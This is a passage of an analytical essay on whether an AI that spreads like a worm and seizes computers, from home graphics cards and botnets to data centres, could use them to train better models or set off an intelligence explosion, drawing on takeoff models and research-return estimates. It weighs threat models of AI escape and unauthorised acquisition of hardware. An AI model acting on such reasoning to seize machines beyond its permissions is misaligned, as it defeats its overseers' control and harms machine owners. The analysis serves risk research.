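The strongest reply to these estimates is that an AI capable of spreading across the internet would not rely on home computers for this. It could look for data-centre processors instead, and would need far fewer of them. According to the figures in *Covenant-72B*, each B200 sustained about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same as 50 of the home cards. About 20,000 B200s would therefore match the million home cards, and with eight processors in each machine, the program would have to seize only 2,500 machines. It would need about 110,000 processors to finish a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in 100 days.

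One data centre might be enough. Epoch AI estimates that a leading site could in theory sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to 30 million of the home cards. At that rate, it could train Grok 4 in 19 days. Copying would also be quick over a fast connection, since a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits a second.

There are far fewer targets of this kind. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI processors at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, an earlier NVIDIA chip. The largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, almost 2 per cent of the total. A program that broke into one such site could gain more computing power for training than it would from a million home computers. The history of worms is little help in judging how likely such a break-in is, because a large data centre is a single target whose operators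 monitor its activity.

An AI might seek out smaller groups of processors at universities and less careful companies. This would give it more targets, but the connections between them would be slower, and training would depend on methods such as DiLoCo. Covenant-72B shows that 20 such groups can train a fairly good model. At the rate of that run, 20 groups would take almost two centuries to perform the operations used to train Grok 4. With 14,000 groups, it would take about 100 days if adding groups didn't reduce efficiency.

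### Using smaller models

The other reply is that an AI could use a smaller model that could run on many more machines. A model with 26 billion weights takes up 13 gigabytes if each weight is stored in four bits, and copying it at 100 megabits a second takes 17 minutes instead of 22 hours. Cheap devices are also plentiful. La Nouvelle Tribune mentions the Kimwolf botnet, which infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model in Anthropic's experiment, each producing a page of text in 43 minutes.

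Anthropic's study did not find a model that was both capable enough to replicate and small enough to run on cheap devices. Of the openly available models Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices, in four of five trials. The devices had no password on the entry point it used, and Kopalnia Wiedzy reports that a more powerful program on a separate server also directed the spread. Anthropic expects small models to become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This forecast is less certain than it sounds because it extrapolates from the models' general ability, not from replication tests.

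Smaller models also take much less computation to train. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to model size, so a model with a tenth of the weights needs about a hundredth of the operations. The million home cards could train such a model in six days, or two months at a tenth of the efficiency. They could repeat the training of Covenant-72B in 13 hours, or less than six days at the lower efficiency.

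But the new model has to be better than the one already spreading, which its developer trained on large amounts of data with well-connected processors. A botnet that started from nothing would have to repeat all this work just to match it. A small model trained in a week on seized computers would probably be worse than the model that designed it, unless that model had also found a much more efficient way to train.

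It would make more sense for a spreading AI to improve its existing weights. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate machines can make without waiting for one another. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 machines taking part by Epoch AI's count. Generating attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the model's 32 billion weights. The machines making attempts could use slightly outdated weights, so slow connections did less harm.

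Reinforcement learning is the most plausible way for a large number of seized machines to produce a better model, because it turns extra attempts into lasting improvements. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and a smaller number of well-connected processors to update the weights. Like repeated attempts, it depends on at least one copy having some chance of success. INTELLECT-2 discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score, because they contained nothing to learn from. However many machines are used, the model therefore can't learn from a problem that every copy fails until practice on easier problems has made a correct answer possible.

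## What takeoff models predict when computing power jumps

Suppose an AI system has seized many machines and can use them for research on its own software. According to *Why AI may not foom*, an AI that gained extra computing power would probably use it to make itself superintelligent. The fourth premise of the argument from worms makes the narrower claim that higher capability speeds up further improvement enough for the process to sustain itself. Economists have an equation for research that builds on its own results, and a few lines of algebra show how a sudden gain in computing power would affect such research.

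### An equation for research that feeds on itself

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Jones's central equation gives the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The duplication exponent λ is at most 1, and usually lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The difficulty exponent β measures how fast new improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of technology proportional to L^λ/A^β. If β is 0.75, each doubling of A reduces the growth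 rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by about 40 per cent.

With a fixed number of researchers, technology's percentage growth keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because exponential population growth kept adding researchers.

AI changes this because better software can itself supply more researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs it. If a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers, software that is twice as efficient lets it run 2,000, and so does a second data centre. In symbols, L = C·A, which assumes that AI systems do all the research. Substituting this for L in Jones's equation gives:

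dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

More efficient software adds researchers, which raises the exponent p by λ, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements, which lowers p by β.

### Explosion or fizzle

If C is constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Growth in this equation is singular whenever p is above 1, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and A still rises without limit but more slowly than any exponential.

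Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show the same thing without calculus, using a toy model of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, while the number of researchers doubles.

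Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Jones's equation, when research effort grows exponentially, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so r = λ/β. Both r and p are therefore above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, for example, r is about 0.67, p is 0.75, and progress slows.

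Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They think this may be roughly the pace at which the most capable AI systems were improving when they wrote, including gains from hardware growth. If r is 3 and the first doubling still takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

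Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. Some limit will make the equation fail first, just as exponential population growth ends when food runs short. He also points out that the sharp division at p = 1 comes partly from the choice of equation. If dA/dt were proportional to A·log A, growth would eventually outpace every exponential but would never reach infinity at a finite date. The same is true of many processes in which each round of improvement takes some minimum time. A value of p above 1 therefore means that progress keeps accelerating as long as the equation holds.

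### Efficiency is not intelligence

Ord cautions that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. When A doubles, the same hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, but they are no smarter. The equation therefore doesn't show that AI becomes more intelligent, and the argument that a million copies of a model amount to a better one has the same gap.

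He regards the result as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and presumably would when that was more useful. But he doesn't think unlimited efficiency would guarantee superhuman ability at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off on problems whose answers it can't.

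*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. This lets the model include greater intelligence, but the conversion rate has to be estimated, and Forethought calls its assumptions about it speculative.

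### A sudden jump in computing power

Ord keeps computing power constant when asking whether progress will accelerate, as do Eth and Davidson. The results below for a sudden jump follow from the equation but do not appear in their work.

If C rises m-fold overnight, progress at any given level of A becomes m^λ times as fast, because C enters the equation only through the factor C^λ. The time from one level of A to another therefore shrinks by a factor of m^λ, whatever the value of p. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that an AI with 10,000 times the computing power might improve itself ten times as fast. That implies a λ of 0.25, because 10,000^0.25 is 10. His fifty years of slow improvement would then take five.

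If p is above 1, the model reaches a singularity even without extra hardware, and the time left until then is 1/((λ − β)·δ·C^λ·A^(λ − β)). Multiplying the hardware by m also divides this time by m^λ. In the version of the toy model that explodes, λ is 1, so starting with four times the hardware would cut the time from eight months to two.

If p is below 1, the jump doesn't cause an explosion. Four times the hardware would shorten the doublings in the other version of the toy model from 2, 3 and 4.5 months to about 0.5, 0.75 and 1.1, but each would still take half as long again as the last. After a long time t, the solution of the equation approaches:

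A ≈ ((β − λ)·δ·C^λ·t)^(1/(β − λ))

Multiplying computing power C by m multiplies A by m^(λ/(β − λ)). The percentage growth rate approaches 1/((β − λ)·t), which does not depend on C, so growth eventually returns to the rate it would have had without the extra machines.

The faster growth can last for decades and make A far higher. Suppose again that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, and that A is growing at 10 per cent a year when computing power rises 10,000-fold. Growth jumps to 1,000 per cent a year. After one year it is still about 29 times as fast as it would have been without the jump, after ten years about five times, and after forty about twice. If nothing else intervened, A would eventually be 100 million times higher than without the jump.

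The fourth premise is about a self-sustaining process, and a jump in computing power does not create one in this equation. But the difference might not matter to people living through the first few years. Ord notes that if AI merely made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year and face many of the same dangers. The effect of a jump thus depends heavily on how fast the system was improving before it seized the extra computing power, and the AI in Yudkowsky's example was improving very slowly.

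How much extra computing power speeds up progress also depends on λ. Compressing fifty years of progress into one takes 50 times the computing power if λ is 1, 2,500 times if it is 0.5, and more than six million times if it is 0.25. With Yudkowsky's implied λ, the roughly 75-fold gain from a worm as large as Slammer would shorten the fifty years to 17.

A modern system would start with much more hardware and so have less to gain. By Epoch AI's estimates, all the world's AI processors at the end of 2025 had about 52 times the computing power of one of the largest data centres. An AI that started with one of those data centres to itself and then seized every other AI processor would speed up its research about 2.7 times if λ is 0.25 and seven times if it is 0.5.

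The effect also depends on what the machines can be used for. In Forethought's model, AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments, and each has half the weight. Its middle assumptions imply that 30 times as many AI researchers would make progress only 2.8 times as fast, while having the existing researchers think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. Seized computers mostly provide more researchers. With 10,000 times as many, progress in this model would be about 16 times as fast, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess. If the system could also run 10,000 times as many experiments, progress would be about 250 times as fast. Home computers with slow connections are much better suited to running copies than to large training experiments, so 16 times is the better guide for a botnet.

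### Can more machines turn a fizzle into an explosion?

Yudkowsky's comparison with a pile of uranium implies that jumps in computing power can trigger an intelligence explosion. He returned to the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where k is the return on reinvested intelligence and progress dies out if k is below 1. He thought vastly more computing power might raise an AI's k from below 1 to above 1, but he saw "very little way" to quantify the probability.

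The equation does not allow for this, because its closest counterpart to k, 2^(λ − β), does not depend on the amount of computing power. This is the factor by which each doubling of A changes the speed of the next. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, the factor is 0.84 on either a thousand or ten million processors. Yudkowsky can be right only if λ or β changes with the amount of computing power, or if the equation describes AI research poorly.

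The equation arguably leaves out how scale affects which improvements are worth making. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and makes all of a company's processes 1 per cent better. It would be a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, an AI with many more machines might find it worthwhile to make improvements that were not worthwhile before. The equation leaves this out because it treats research as continuing at full effort however small the reward.

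A second possibility is that a sudden 10,000-fold increase in computing power could make many easy discoveries available at once. AI researchers have had more hardware every year, and some algorithms work only on a large scale, so each increase in scale may have provided new easy discoveries. Eth and Davidson use this as an argument against an explosion, because those discoveries would run out and progress would slow if hardware stopped growing. If they are right, the same reasoning also supports the argument from worms, which involves a sudden increase in hardware.

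For that to happen, the AI would have to use its machines as one large system, which is the task scattered computers do worst. The supply of new improvements is also finite in both cases. The AI would work through the easy ones at its new scale and then need another jump in computing power to get more. These possibilities could make a seizure's effect larger than m^λ, perhaps much larger, but they are weak evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

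Yudkowsky's own scenario for an explosion is consistent with this. In it, the AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals "orders of magnitude more hardware". These quick gains run out, but by then they have made the AI intelligent enough to design molecular machinery and build much faster processors, which keep the explosion going.

### When better software wins more machines

The analysis so far assumes that the system seizes machines only once. If it instead seized more as it improved, computing power would become part of the feedback loop. This case is also an extension of the equation, not a published result.

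Let C be proportional to A^γ, where γ measures how strongly improvement brings in new machines. If γ is 1, doubling A doubles the computing power. Substituting this into the equation adds λγ to the exponent, so p = 1 + λ + λγ − β. With λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 and γ = 1, p rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The growth rate of A, which would have fallen over time, now rises, and without other limits A would reach infinity in finite time.

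It never gets there, because the supply of machines is limited. Once the system has every machine it can reach, C stops growing and p falls back to 0.75. The table compares this loop with a sudden jump and with no seizure at all. In each case A starts out growing at 10 per cent a year before any seizure, and the system can acquire at most 10,000 times its original computing power.

| How the system acquires machines | Growth rate at the start | Time until A is 10,000 times higher | Growth rate at that point |
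|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% a year | 360 years | 1% a year |
| Gradually, as A rises | 10% a year | 36 years | 100% a year |
| All at once | 1,000% a year | 3.6 years | 100% a year |

Only the gradual case contains a self-reinforcing loop through computing power. Its growth rate rises tenfold over 36 years, then halves over the next four because there are no more machines to take. A system that seizes all the machines at once never accelerates after the first day, but it reaches the same point in a tenth of the time. Whatever numbers are used, the gradual system can't overtake the other one, because it has to improve before it can take more machines and so never has more of them than a system that took them all at the start. Its growth accelerates because a shortage of machines held it back at first.

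The speed of worms therefore works against the loop, which forms only if the number of machines depends on how capable the system has become. Forethought assumes that AI software has recently been doubling every three months. At that rate, it improves by about 0.005 per cent in the ten minutes that Slammer needed to reach most of its targets. A worm that fast would finish spreading before the system had become noticeably better at anything, so computing power would jump once and then stay where it was.

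The Toronto worm fits that description better than Slammer does, because its spread depended on how well its model could break into each machine. An AI that kept finding new software flaws could also keep gaining machines as it improved.

Whether this would be enough depends on γ, which has to be larger than β/λ − 1 for growth to accelerate. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, the threshold is 0.5, so each doubling of A has to increase computing power by at least 41 per cent. With Yudkowsky's implied λ of 0.25 and the same β, the threshold is 2, so each doubling has to at least quadruple computing power. That would be demanding for a system that takes the easiest machines first. The gains would also be uneven. The flaw that WannaCry used was present on roughly 400 million systems, while most flaws open far fewer. An AI might gain a huge number of machines from one discovery and almost none from the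 next ten, which would look more like a few separate jumps than a steady loop.

If A measures only efficiency, raising it helps the system take over machines mainly because the system can make more attempts and smaller devices can run its model. Each of those devices adds little computing power. A strong feedback loop would probably require the system to get better at breaking into well-defended data centres. The equation can represent that improvement only through the same rough conversion of skill into copies.

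### What other models predict

Forecasts of takeoff speed differ on what drives takeoff, and few consider stolen hardware. One of the faster forecasts is the research supplement that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. It estimates how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and then how much AI would speed up the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since worked with two colleagues on the AI Futures Model (2026). The speeds attributed to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and *AI 2027* in this table come from Forethought's paper.

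| Model | What sets the pace | Predicted speed | Place for seized computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | effort divided by difficulty | days or weeks are plausible | adds to effort |
| Yudkowsky | return on reinvested intelligence | anything from seconds to years | named as an early gain |
| Christiano | gradual growth in world output | a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | no specific place |
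| *AI 2027* | human research time and AI speedup | faster than about 80 per cent of the outcomes in Forethought's model | could only increase the speedup |
| Eth and Davidson | r, the return on software research | doublings every few days or less, if r is above 1 | excluded, because hardware is constant |
| Forethought | r, the initial speedup and the limits of software | probably more than three years of progress in one | excluded from the main model |

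Bostrom's rule is the most general. Jones's equation is a special case of it, with L^λ as the effort and A^β as the difficulty of achieving a given percentage improvement. Seized computers increase the effort, but the rule can't show whether progress will then accelerate without an assumption about how the difficulty changes. Bostrom's categories of takeoff, which range from minutes to centuries, reflect the fact that the rule leaves this open.

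Christiano's prediction is about the whole economy. He argues that merely very powerful AI will change the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. Applied to worms, his argument supports the objection that, in Gwern's story, less capable programs would already have reached the vulnerable machines. Yudkowsky has replied that earlier versions of an invention often don't work at all. The Wright brothers' early prototypes, for example, were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for self-improvement, which may have a threshold, than for seizing computers, which criminals have done for decades with ordinary programs.

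Forethought makes the most detailed forecast. It considers a point at which AI replaces each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. It estimates that software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a middle estimate of 8, and afterwards accelerates or slows according to r. As software approaches its limits, r falls to zero. Those limits are also a guess, and Forethought places them between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency.

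After running the model many times with different assumptions, Forethought puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 per cent. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, counting both software and hardware gains. Three such years took AI from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one would require either implausibly large efficiency gains or a major new approach to AI. It contrasts this with the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

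These forecasts could be too low if the software seized a large amount of computing power, because Forethought's main model keeps computing power constant. The model treats a tenfold increase in effective training computation as about a year of recent progress. By that measure, 10,000 times the computing power would immediately add about four years of progress, on top of any gains from faster research, if the AI could use all of it for training as well as a data centre does. A million home computers would fall far short of that gain.

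Some models do include growing computing power. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and Forethought's paper, published an earlier model in 2023 that centres on computing power. It covers research on better chips, higher spending on hardware and the period when AI can do only part of the work. Such a model could include seized machines as free extra hardware, though they would arrive far more suddenly than purchased machines do.

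Forethought also tested a variant in which computing power grows 4,096-fold over five years and then stops. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose from about 18 to 32 per cent. The extra hardware may account for only part of this increase, because the variant also starts from a higher r and sets the limits of software further away. Computing power also grows on a fixed schedule however capable the AI becomes, so even this variant has no feedback loop in which better software leads to more machines.

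## How strong the feedback in AI research is

The fourth premise requires that improvement can sustain itself. This depends on r, the return on software research, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Researchers have to estimate r from past progress, and humans did almost all of the research behind that progress. Applying the existing estimates to an AI system that improves itself therefore assumes that AI systems doing research will face the same difficulties.

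### Estimating the returns to research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats software research as arguably the closest proxy for the research that improves AI. According to Forethought, the best data come from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Epoch AI estimates that each time the number of researchers in this field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Forethought adjusts this figure in five steps.

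| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't try out algorithms on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, but it considers anything from 0.4 to 3.6 possible. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that r will be above 1 when AI takes over the research.

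The central value of r depends heavily on the first adjustment, which accounts for capability. Forethought doubles r, a compromise between a factor of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other steps stay the same, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0 and 2.5 gives about 1.5. Without this adjustment, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow. Eth and Davidson also rely heavily on Epoch AI's figures, so their case for an explosion is not independent support for Forethought's.

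Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make a simpler estimate from language models. They assume that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability fell by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency tripled. Leading companies' staff and computing power also roughly tripled each year. Efficiency therefore grew about as fast as research effort, which implies a return of 1, on the boundary. But this is the return to staff and computing power combined, and AI researchers running on fixed hardware would add to the staff but not to the computing power.

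### When experiments need computing power

An AI researcher can propose a better training method in minutes, but finding out whether it works may require training a model. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers will mostly wait for their turn on the hardware. This compute bottleneck is less severe if careful thought can replace experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If a company responds by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the company keeps the same mix because neither input is useful without the other, the elasticity is 0. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

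A small difference in elasticity has a very large effect after a large jump. The table shows how research effort changes in the standard equation if researchers and computing power start with equal weight. It doesn't account for overlap between people working in parallel, which would reduce all the gains.

| Elasticity | 10,000 times the researchers | Further gain from 10,000 times the computing power for experiments |
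|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the effort | 5,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 2 | about 2,550 times | about 4 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort, because the supply of experiments limits it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends on this elasticity. If it is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the usual condition. If it is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by the weight of thinking in research, so the condition is harder to meet. If it is below 1, software can explode only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

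### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year. For each, they compared research computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the first version of the analysis, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If that estimate is right, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, and a shortage of hardware would not prevent an explosion.

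The second version assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading models of its time. Those models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't replace these experiments with more staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

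Both answers are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in an analysis of how companies vary that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

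The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop crosses the boundary that determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible.

Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 and calls this an important assumption. It also argues that fixed hardware would slow progress less than one might expect. The most valuable experiments are about as large as the leading models. Companies have not been able to run more of these experiments as computing power grew, because the models grew too. Improvements made after the main training run also depend less on large experiments. Forethought therefore lowers r only from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of growth in experiments.

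Interviews with researchers suggest that computing power is a mild bottleneck. *AI 2027* reports that AI researchers expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If the same relationship held for increases, ten times the computing power would make them about 1.7 times as fast, and 10,000 times would make them about eight times as fast. The last figure is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 guess of tenfold, but it extrapolates far beyond anything the researchers have experienced.

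Whitfill and Anson Ho have since argued for better experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI in 2025. They attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and say that earlier work used flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

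### What the bottleneck does to the argument from worms

A compute bottleneck weakens the case for an explosion from software alone, but it makes extra computing power more valuable. In the table above, a 10,000-fold increase in hardware for experiments is worth a factor of about 4 when researchers can replace experiments and 5,000 when they mostly can't. Anyone who expects AI research to stall for lack of hardware therefore has more reason to worry about self-propagating software seizing it.

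Forethought's estimate of r also contains this effect. Forethought assumes that hardware stops growing, and so makes two adjustments that together lower r from 4 to 1.7. An AI that seized 10,000 times its original computing power would get much of that hardware growth immediately, but only once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes nearly eight years.

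All this requires machines that can run useful experiments. Home computers can contribute if small experiments are enough, but they are of little help if only experiments at the scale of the leading models count, because they are so bad at training large models together. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for the possibility that small experiments are enough. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many.

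Training Covenant-72B took roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The million home graphics cards in the earlier example could run between 60 and 630 experiments of that size a year, depending on their efficiency. One of the largest data centres could run one in about half an hour. The home cards would greatly increase the computing power of an AI that started on a thousand processors, but would add about 3 per cent for one that already had a leading data centre.

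Hardware can also limit how much a better algorithm improves an AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Their appendix gives an extreme example in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality beyond the level of the computation has no effect. In this example, an AI with fixed hardware could keep finding better algorithms without becoming more capable. Ten times the computing power for training would then raise its capability a hundredfold, because the extra computation would also let it benefit from the better algorithms it had already found.

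This case is unusually favourable to a sudden seizure of computers, because capability would jump. However, the jump depends on large training runs, so it gives an AI a reason to target data centres but little reason to target home computers.

### Measurements from 2026

AI systems have begun to improve AI research in small ways. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent.

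Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, a model that much better has to double research effort to keep the process going at the same relative pace. That is about 15 per cent more research effort for each point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

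The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, while 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

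That conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that the survey implies. But the 9 per cent is based on a self-reported fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a separate survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. Research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research depends on more than engineering.

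An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase, and several company figures suggest one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

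Both companies produced these figures about their own products, and none directly measures research progress. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure, since a longer program may be no better than a shorter one. The comparison of research decisions is more informative because AI systems that do research are often said to be weak at judging what to try next. Together the figures make it likely that the feedback is getting stronger, but they don't show how close it is to the threshold.

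### Temporary and partial acceleration

Crossing the threshold might not lead to lasting acceleration. Suppose that running a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power used by that process to zero, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. AI should do best at tasks where a program can quickly check the result, such as making existing software run faster, and worse at designing new kinds of model, which are slow and expensive to test.

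AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else, because many tasks in the wider economy depend on data that nobody has collected or on judgement that no program can score. An AI this narrow might still speed up its own development for a while, and the skills needed to take over computers are easier to test automatically than most other skills. The fourth premise therefore doesn't require an AI that is good at everything.

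A fast intelligence explosion does require AI that can do research without people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do, and none of which can fully replace another. Greater efficiency lets AI do more work on the tasks it can already do with the same hardware, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Seizing machines has the same effect as greater efficiency, so it would not reduce that share.

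The tasks that still need humans slow research at an AI company, but they could stop research by an AI on seized computers, which would have no human colleagues and would have to persuade or pay people to help. The surveys of Anthropic's engineers and METR's technical workers measure people working with AI, so even a large reported gain would not show that the same AI could continue alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on AI replacing human labour and leaves the shortage of computing power for experiments to future research.

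### What forecasters and sceptics expect

Forecasters have mostly considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely in the near future. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software gains, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent. These forecasts predate the changes of 2026, so they may not reflect what the same people would say now.

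Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure for a different event. In May 2026 he estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible because an AI could design its successor without help but take as long as people do, or produce one that was only slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an AI that can replace human researchers at the same cost from one whose progress accelerates without more hardware or people.

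El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there is no trend to extrapolate from yet, because no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. He writes that experiments designed to produce it gave modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. People also devised every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. He regards the steady relationship between computing power and performance as further evidence against an explosion, since it shows no sudden bend.

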